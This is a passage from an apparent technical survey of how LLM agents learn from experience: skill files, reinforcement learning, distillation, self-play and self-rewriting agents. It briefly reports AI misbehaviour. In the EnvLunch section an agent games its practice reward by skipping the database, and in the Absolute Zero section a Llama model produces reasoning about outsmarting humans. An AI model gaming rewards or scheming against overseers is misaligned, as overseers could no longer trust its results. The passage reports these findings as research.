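| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Anthropic's human-written skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
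| Model's own draft | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Human-written skill after Trace2Skill | 69.8% | 29.7% |
| Model's own draft after Trace2Skill | 40.2% | 24.5% |

The human-written skill helped the larger model but halved the smaller model's success rate, so a skill that helps one model can hurt another. The models' own drafts made almost no difference until the models revised them based on actual attempts.

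Ni and colleagues also tried ReasoningBank-style retrieval of lessons drawn from the same trajectories. The larger model solved 56.0% of the tasks with retrieved lessons and 69.8% with the single revised skill. Part of the gap may come from better diagnosis, because Trace2Skill can inspect files and test fixes, whereas ReasoningBank-style lessons come only from reading the trajectories. They did not try retrieval on questions about tables, because these were too unlike the stored tasks for retrieval to work.

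The revised skills often helped with table questions, but unevenly. One skill from the smaller model raised the larger model's score on WikiTableQuestions by 57.7 points but raised scores on the spreadsheet tasks it came from by only 1 point, so it is unclear what useful information the skill contained. Another skill, based only on the larger model's successful attempts, lowered that model's WikiTableQuestions score by 10.4 points compared with Anthropic's original skill.

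A rule that applies too broadly can do damage. Ni and colleagues found that edits that fixed some tasks broke others the agent had previously solved. For example, an instruction to recalculate every formula could make the agent fail a task that asks for the original values. Rules can also become outdated. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* that none of the memory and skill methods they tested, including Trace2Skill, reliably revised a rule after it had stopped being true, and they note that unsafe rules can persist in the same way.

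### Self-written and human-written skills

Human-written skills usually help agents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks with human-written skills and tested 18 combinations of model and harness on them. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points). Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the relevant procedures in fields where the gains are small.

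The same researchers had three agents write their own skills before solving each task. All three scored lower than they did without skills: Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 by 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5. In the trajectories, some agents never opened the skills they had written, some took effort away from the task to write them, and some followed confident but wrong instructions. An earlier version of the benchmark had found an average loss of 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills.

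These agents wrote their skills before they had attempted anything. In the database example, such an agent could write general advice about dates, but it could not know that `ship_date` was misleading. This explains why self-written skills can fail in SkillsBench while Trace2Skill, which starts from trajectories and correct answers, improves even on a skill from Anthropic.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) supports this explanation. In the study, an agent repeatedly revised its skills after examining its own runs, with at most four candidate revisions per skill. Using GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills. The system had also improved its own procedure for revising skills. Without that step, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, about level with the human-written skills.

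The comparison somewhat favors the machine. Tao and colleagues optimized a skill for each task using feedback from practice runs. The SkillsBench contributors wrote each skill for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, and the rules barred them from including solutions to specific tasks. A person who had watched the agent fail and could test four revisions might also score higher than 56.4%.

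A skill helps only if the agent opens it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skill when each task came with a small, well-matched set, and that bundles of at most three skills worked better than larger ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped when the harness mixed unrelated skills in with the right ones, and that the rate at which Claude loaded skills fell from 62% to 44% when it had to search a collection of 34,000.

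## Moving experience into the model's weights

A lesson stored in the model's weights needs no retrieval and takes up no context, unlike a note or skill file. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to put it there, but it needs far more attempts than writing a note does.

### Why reinforcement learning needs many rollouts

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, runs the agent G times on the same task. Each rollout i gets a reward rᵢ, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its advantage is

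Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes every token the model wrote in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the model.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. For an agent with a 5% success rate, this happens in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), so it needs about 24 rollouts on average to get one group that contains a success. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups contain none. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu et al., 2026) discards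 groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until it has enough informative ones. This makes each update more useful, but the agent still has to generate the discarded rollouts.

Larger groups help only if the model sometimes tries a sequence of actions that succeeds. Gou and colleagues built a small game in which the agent must find a hidden passcode by pressing three buttons in a row, with 18 possible sequences. When the passcode was a sequence the model already chose 60% of the time, GRPO raised its success rate to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was one the model never tried, even groups of 256 rollouts contained no success, and the model learned nothing. An agent that remembers its failed sequences and avoids them would find any passcode within 18 attempts.

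Even in an informative group, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent fixes the export bug after opening ten irrelevant files, training reinforces opening those files too. If it finds the faulty loop but then breaks something else, training discourages the search that found the loop. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for each step according to the environment's response. In AlfWorld, for example, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up" counts in its favor. With this method, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 95.3% on AlfWorld, compared with 92.7% for the best other method tested. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it reached 75.9%, below the best other method's 78.7%. The method also needs lists of phrases that signal success or failure in each environment.

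### Context distillation

Context distillation treats a model with extra text in its input, such as a record of past attempts, as a teacher and trains a copy without that text, the student, to produce the same outputs. For an input x and extra context c, the student's weights θ minimize

L(θ) = KL( p_θ₀(· | x, c) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

where θ₀ stands for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q it is the sum of p log (p/q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

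In the sales database example from the previous section, suppose the model picks the correct column 95% of the time and the misleading one 5% of the time with the note about `ship_date` in its input, but picks the correct one only 10% of the time without the note. The divergence is 0.95 log₂ (0.95/0.10) + 0.05 log₂ (0.05/0.90), or about 2.9 bits. Once training has raised the student's accuracy without the note to 90%, the divergence is only about 0.02 bits.

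An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so applying context distillation directly would mean running the teacher through the whole task again, which uses more environment samples. Gou and colleagues tried having a language model simulate the environment's replies instead. In one text game, the simulated reply to the command "dance" stated that the player couldn't dance there but still awarded ten points, so the teacher tried singing next. Such errors accumulate over a long simulation.

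### Experience Distillation

Gou and colleagues avoid both problems by returning to attempts that the agent has already made. Every point in the record where the agent made a decision becomes a branch point. There, the teacher sees the history so far together with a condensed version of the whole record, including what happened later. It produces one decision, consisting of its reasoning and an action, but the harness never carries out the action. The student sees only the history so far and learns to make the same decision:

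L(θ) = −Σₜ E[ log π_θ(a′ₜ | hₜ) ], with a′ₜ drawn from π_θ₀(· | hₜ, τ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, τ is the record, a′ₜ is the teacher's decision, and π is the probability the model gives to a decision. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the student, this is the KL objective applied separately at each branch point.

In the export example, a teacher given the later test failures might first search for other functions that rely on the loop at the branch point just before the first edit. The student learns to make that search. The procedure then returns to the record, where the original edit comes next, and queries the teacher for a decision at the following step.

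If each branch point were a separate training example, the model would have to process the same long history many times. Gou and colleagues therefore pack a whole record into one sequence, where the teacher's decision and then the action the agent actually took follow each observation. Only the teacher's decisions count toward the loss. This is an approximation, because later decisions now follow text that includes earlier decisions that were never executed. On six text games, packing replaced 4,096 examples with 128 sequences and cut the total time more than tenfold without lowering the average score.

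| Method | 749 software tasks | Six text games (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| No experience (zero-shot) | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Record kept in the input | 76.4% | 45.6 |

Gou and colleagues calculate how much of the in-context gain the weights retained by dividing the gain after distillation by the gain with the record in the input. For the software tasks, this is (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3), or 64.8%. For the games, it is 93.4%. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the recorded attempts, retained only 3.8% of the gain on the software tasks. A likely reason is that the model learns to imitate the mistakes in the record as well as the corrections.

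The method saves environment samples by using more compute. The model retained 31.8% of the gain on the software tasks with one packed sequence per trial and 64.8% with sixteen. With sixteen, the teacher generated about 172 million tokens, 2.79 times the length of the experience.

On the software tasks, Gou and colleagues compared the method with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that usually trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. PPO used 504.9 rollouts per task and reached 17.7%. Collecting experience for distillation took about 53 rollouts per task, 9.6 times fewer. On the games, GRPO used 448 rollouts per task and its best average score was 29.9, while distillation used about 8, or 57.2 times fewer. That ratio somewhat overstates distillation's advantage, because GRPO reached its best score after 240 rollouts, and stopping there would have reduced the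 ratio to about 31. PPO's score was still at its highest when training ended, so it might have improved further.

### Unseen tasks and repeated cycles

The scores in the table come from the tasks that supplied the experience, so Gou and colleagues also tested the software model on 494 tasks it had not trained on. Its success rate on these tasks rose from 4.62% to 8.84%, and the gain was about the same on the 278 tasks from unfamiliar repositories as on the rest. So the model learned something general, but it gained only 4 points on the new tasks compared with 46 on the old ones, which suggests that most of what it learned was specific to the training tasks.

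Gou and colleagues kept a record only if the agent eventually solved the task after at least one failed trial, and all 749 tasks have such a record. The results therefore don't show how the method performs on tasks the agent never solves. The base models are in-house, which makes independent replication difficult.

In a test of continual learning, the agent attempted each of six games four times, the model trained on the resulting experience, and the cycle began again without the old records. After five cycles, or 20 attempts per game, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0, which shows that gains can accumulate in the weights. But the games stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether learning a new game would erase skill at an old one.

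### Self-distillation from the model's own attempts

In Experience Distillation, the student learns from the teacher's decisions. In on-policy self-distillation, the student makes its own attempt, and the same model, with extra information in its input, scores each token of that attempt.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this approach to learn from error messages and other detailed feedback. Their method, SDPO, takes a question x, the student's answer y and feedback f, and gives each token yₜ the advantage

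Aₜ = log [ π_θ(yₜ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) ]

where y_<t is the answer up to that token. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback told it to leave out n. When it reassessed its answer with that feedback, it disagreed mainly with the tokens that set the end of the range. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.04, for instance, the token's advantage is log 0.05, or about −3. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. The model only has to rescore text it has already written, which is much faster than writing a new answer.

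On 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The model apparently trained on the same problems used for the final score, with half of the tests held back, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would do on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on separate test questions in science and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from another attempt. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these questions, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons.

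A model can learn from error messages even when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single problems that the original model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. GRPO can't learn from such a problem until one of its attempts succeeds.

The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training also became unstable when the teacher changed as fast as the student. Accuracy then peaked at 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when the teacher was a slow-moving average of the student's past weights.

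Gou and colleagues also tried an on-policy version of their method, which worked much less well. On two text games, it retained 9.1% and 0.4% of the in-context gain, while the standard version retained over 96% on both. They suspect that the student, without the record, rarely made the good moves the record would have suggested, so the teacher had no chance to reinforce them. This may also explain why SDPO worked better. An error message usually concerns something the model has just written, whereas a lesson from a text game may concern a room the student never enters.

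Another risk is that the agent learns wrong lessons when the extra information is a skill it wrote for itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECOS* that self-distillation gives the most weight to skills that change the model's output most, whether or not the change is an improvement, so errors in a skill return through later updates. Their method compares the outcomes of different commands in similar situations to decide how far to trust the teacher. On unseen AlfWorld tasks, without skills in their input, agents trained this way with 3 and 7 billion parameters beat GRPO by 11.0 and 7.6 points, respectively.

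### Learning how the environment works

A failed rollout also shows how the environment responds to each action, which a final reward of zero leaves out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, add two exercises to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model predicts what it will observe after an action, and it infers which action led from one observation to the next. The total loss is

L = L_RL + λ_SP L_SP + λ_ID L_ID

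where L_SP and L_ID are the prediction errors on the two exercises. Their weights, λ_SP and λ_ID, shrink to zero during training so that the model increasingly concentrates on the task itself. The exercises reuse existing rollouts and need no new environment samples.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the exercises to GRPO raised success on AlfWorld from 72.8% to 77.4% and on WebShop from 56.8% to 67.0%. With the 7B model the gains were under 3 points, less than the variation between runs. Baselines also differ widely between papers. Huo and colleagues, using a figure from earlier work, report that plain GRPO with the same 1.5B model scores 71.4% on WebShop, which is higher than EnvRL's result with GRPO.

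State2State turns exploration into practice tasks. A program takes random actions in the environment and saves some of the observations it reaches. The agent then starts from the same initial state and must reach one of those observations. A simple text match determines the reward. The agent then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. With Qwen3-4B, the practice raised the final success rate from 86.1% to 92.0% on AlfWorld and from 49.6% to 55.5% on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Practice alone lowered the model's ScienceWorld score from 23.6% to 21.0%. Lei and colleagues did not match total compute, so some of the benefit may come from the additional training.

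*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to databases. A program builds and runs a random query. The agent sees only the result and must find a query that produces it. The agent could cheat by writing a query that just prints the result, so Liu and colleagues run its query on hidden copies of the database with some rows deleted, where the correct result is different. When trained without these copies, the agent stopped querying the database, and accuracy on held-out practice tasks fell from the untrained model's 28.1% to 16.8%. With the copies, it rose to 46.1%.

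This warm-up improved accuracy on six data-analysis benchmarks by 9.3 points for a 9B model and 9.6 points for a 4B model, averaged over different amounts of later training. It also helped more than training on tasks that the model wrote for itself. To match the warmed-up model's accuracy at its smallest training budget, the model without the warm-up needed 8 to 32 times as many labeled examples, and on one benchmark it never caught up in the range tested. The method saves human labels, but the warm-up itself used 1,600 practice tasks with eight rollouts each, or 12,800 environment samples. Using that many samples to save labels is worthwhile when the environment is a database that returns results in moments, but a poor choice when each attempt is a laboratory experiment.

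### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting can occur because training on a new task changes weights that the model also uses for earlier tasks. How much a model forgets depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, across dozens of training settings. In language models, supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning caused much less. The KL divergence between the trained and original models predicted how much a model forgot.

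Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning the model trains on its own outputs. They found that this mattered more than the penalty many reinforcement learning methods apply for moving away from the original model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a 3B model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. It also found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting.

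Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the on-policy explanation. They argue that much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning comes from the choice of learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) and batch size (the number of examples per update). On a tool-use task, reducing both lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities. They then compared fine-tuning with an on-policy method in which the model, shown an example answer, acts as teacher for its own attempts. For each method, they chose the settings with the best combined result on new and old abilities.

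| New task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Fine-tuning: gain / loss on older abilities | On-policy self-distillation: gain / loss on older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 points | 37.0 / 3.2 points |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 points | 28.5 / 2.1 points |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 points | 26.7 / 5.4 points |

Fine-tuning is competitive on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the bar exam. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to reduce the risk of forgetting without being necessary. The choice of settings may not explain the whole difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since *RL's Razor* also tried many settings and still found a gap.

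Forgetting is easy to miss if developers measure only the new task. Choosing the fine-tuning settings by the chemistry score alone gained another 2.2 points on the chemistry questions but lost another 7.1 on older abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor how far the weights had moved reliably signalled forgetting. Testing three older abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) was enough to select the same settings as testing their full set of nine. Most of the losses were in tasks that require the model to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or refusals, while multiple-choice scores fell less.

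Gou and colleagues likewise found that Experience Distillation worked better with a lower learning rate and more passes through the data, but they don't report what the model forgot. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, so the method is not on-policy. But the teacher is the same model with more text in its input, so its outputs may be closer to the student's own than a human's or another model's would be. No one has tested whether they are close enough to protect older abilities.

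## Training on tasks and rewards the model produces itself

State2State and EnvLunch use simple programs to generate practice tasks. A model can also write its own tasks, attempt them, score the attempts and train on the results. This loop needs no human labels, so it could in principle run as long as someone pays for the computing. As with other forms of self-improvement, how well it works depends mostly on where the scores come from.

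### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in two roles. As proposer it writes short programming puzzles, and as solver it tries to answer them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output that Python returns when it runs the program on that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
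- Abduction: find an input that makes the program return a given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs, including examples the solver hasn't seen.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts the letters of a word and drops repeats, with "banana" as the input. Python returns "abn", which is the correct answer to the deduction puzzle. For the abduction puzzle, Python accepts any input that gives "abn", such as "nab".

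Python computes the answer to each puzzle, so the proposer doesn't need to know it. Python also rejects programs that crash, import certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Each prompt to the proposer includes a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

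The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The reward for a puzzle is 1 minus the solver's solve rate, except that a puzzle the solver never solves gets 0 because it gives the solver no success to learn from. A puzzle the solver always solves also gets 0, because the solver has nothing left to learn from it. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest puzzles that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts at a puzzle, one success gives a reward of 0.875, four give 0.5, and seven give 0.125.

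This training raised the combined average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4 on human-written coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practiced only on code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8, below four of the models trained on curated problems. Bigger coding models gained more (5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion), and Llama-3.1-8B gained the least, at 3.2 points. The Llama model also produced some reasoning about outsmarting humans, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such systems still need oversight.

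When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role and not the proposer, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7 points gained. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt lowered the final score more, to 43.8. Varied puzzles with reliable answers seem to matter more than the reward for difficulty.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same loop outside programming puzzles, to agents that search for information, and claims to match or exceed strong supervised baselines.

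### Majority votes in place of a checker

For many questions, no program can compute the answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 responses to each unlabeled question and treats the most common answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on half of the responses.

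This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. The model trained on the test questions, but without their answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on others, so it had not just learned which answers to repeat.

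The first votes on AIME 2024 were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this by the scatter of wrong answers. Suppose the most common of 64 answers is wrong and has 11 votes, the correct answer has 4, and the other 49 are all different mistakes. Those 49 correctly get no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct. But the share of correct rewards overstates the quality of the signal, because training in this example reinforces only the 11 wrong answers. Gains are also smaller on harder questions. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 45.4 points on the easiest of five levels and by 16.8 on the hardest.

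Sampling more answers doesn't help majority voting when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a small sample may favor the right answer by luck, but a large one will almost always favor the wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision, so their method targets only the errors that come from small samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict criteria, which should remove many weak votes but would still let through a mistake the model makes consistently.

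Voting also works poorly when a question has several correct answers, because it rewards one and penalizes the rest. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case and notes that most later methods still rely on how often an answer appears.

### Self-edits

A model can also write its own training material for a task that someone else supplies. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model fine-tunes on the self-edits that led to the best scores, so it learns to write more useful ones. The questions come with reference answers, so the model doesn't judge its own work.

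The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

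SEAL training improved results by 7.3 points over untrained self-edits when the model learned a single passage, but by only 2.8 points when it learned 200 passages together. The training took two rounds of 50 passages each, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. Scoring each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a model. When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined.

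In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-1B chose how to train itself on grid puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, for instance by setting the learning rate or adding rotated or flipped copies of the examples. SEAL training raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct solution from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight with a configuration designed by people. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's model chooses only the data and the settings, while the update procedure stays fixed.

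Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions, which would let SEAL learn from unlabeled text. The method would then depend on how well the model can check itself.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure that ability with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, and J(f) is its average score. The verifier g gives each answer a rating û_g, and the function w turns that rating into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The gap is how much the average score rises when the answers are weighted this way. In self-training, f and g are the same model.

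Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 32% + 18% = 50% of all its answers, and 64% of those are correct. This is a gap of 24 points over its original accuracy, and training on the accepted answers can move the model toward 64%. If it accepted 80% of both correct and wrong answers, the gap would be zero and the filter would provide no training signal. Majority voting depends on a similar gap, since it helps only if the most common answer is correct more often than a single sampled answer.

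Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions, probably because a model that lacks the fact can't recognize the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised this by 17 percentage points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better at checking sudoku.

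With an outside check, training doesn't depend on the model's ability to judge its own answers. Python, for example, can grade a puzzle even if the model can't. Without such a check, self-training can still raise scores for reasons unrelated to judgment. Two of the models in *Mind the Gap* improved more than filtering could account for, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

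### Sharpening or new ability

Many researchers suspect that this kind of training mainly sharpens a model, making it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises that rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but it adds no new ability if the test is whether any of the 256 attempts succeeds.

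*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the earlier Limit-of-RLVR study found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often raises pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowers it. Song and colleagues found that self-training similarly raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. They suggest that the model fails to identify its rare correct answers as correct, so training makes them even rarer.

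The Absolute Zero results are consistent with sharpening. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 on the same tests, almost exactly what the base model reached through self-play. Self-play may have brought out the same abilities as ordinary training after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested only one answer per question, so we can't tell from their scores whether it did.

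Zuo and colleagues have some evidence against the narrowest version of the argument, that training only makes a model give its most common answer more often. On AMC, another mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy. The original model may still have produced the right answers occasionally.

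The curriculum paper makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model. It counts an ability as new if the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. It also argues that reward learning first needs some external structure, because problems that no attempt solves give no learning signal, as in the passcode game of Gou and colleagues. This is compatible with the sharpening results, which mostly concern training without such structure.

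Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a high score can overstate what the base model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. If sharpening on easier problems lets the model occasionally solve harder ones, a further round can sharpen those too. The evidence makes sharpening the most likely result when a model learns only from its own answers, but it does not establish a fixed ceiling.

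### Plateaus and collapse

In practice, repeated rounds soon stop producing gains. When Song and colleagues repeated self-training on grade-school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that proposer-solver loops also often plateau or collapse after a few rounds.

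Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed one such loop for 15 rounds. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero, a system in which a questioner writes problems and a solver's majority vote supplies the answers. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9.

R-Zero's reward for the questioner may contribute to the decline. If p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the majority, the reward before any penalty is

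r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

This is 0 when all the answers agree and peaks at 1 when half of them do. The questioner therefore learns to write problems that divide the solver's answers, and a majority vote is less reliable on those problems. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers falls from 79% to 63% during training. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it falls from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Absolute Zero also pushes toward hard problems, but Python's answers don't become less accurate as the problems get harder.

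The problems can also become repetitive. R-Zero penalizes near-duplicates, but *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that it compares problems only within the current batch, so old ones can return in later rounds. Comparing wording also misses problems that exercise the same skill in different words.

To detect when a loop is running out of new material, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on the problems and answers from one round and measure how much worse it predicts those from the next:

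C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

where D_t is the text from round t and ℓ is the average prediction error per token. In the R-Zero run, C_t reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, while standard measures of diversity and reward variance gave no clear warning. Their method stops training when C_t stays low for two rounds. This can prevent a decline but doesn't produce further improvement, and C_t measures novelty rather than correctness, so a batch of unusual but wrong answers could also score well.

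Another remedy is to add some outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the question writer a few human-written examples and trains on medium-difficulty problems, both human-written and model-generated.

Not all models plateau early. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a vision-language model trained without external data improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds. Its average accuracy was still rising at round five, when it reached 56.6%. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since R-Zero's decline began only at round nine.

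## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve itself by editing the program around the model without changing the model's weights. Any such agent needs a rule for accepting edits. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the strictest rule, since it rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with two pieces of software. One handles the task at hand, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The machine tries to maximize its utility, the total reward it can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

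u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at time t. The proof searcher works through pairs of a new program and a candidate proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

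If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of waiting includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that a rewrite has higher utility than waiting therefore takes those later rewrites into account. On this basis, Schmidhuber claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources, and that the machine can't get stuck after taking a small early gain.

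The proofs need axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the cost of each computation, the rewards, and how the environment may respond. Even with these axioms, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and the machine must pass up any change it can't prove is an improvement. It must also pass up many improvements whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has.

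Nobody can write the axioms for an LLM agent. Suppose the agent that fixed the export bug considers adding a tool that runs the tests after every edit. Proving that the tool raises the agent's expected success would require a formal account of how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool's output, and of which bugs the agent will meet. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Instead of requiring a proof, they test a change by building the changed agent and counting how many benchmark tasks it solves.

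### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The algorithm picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
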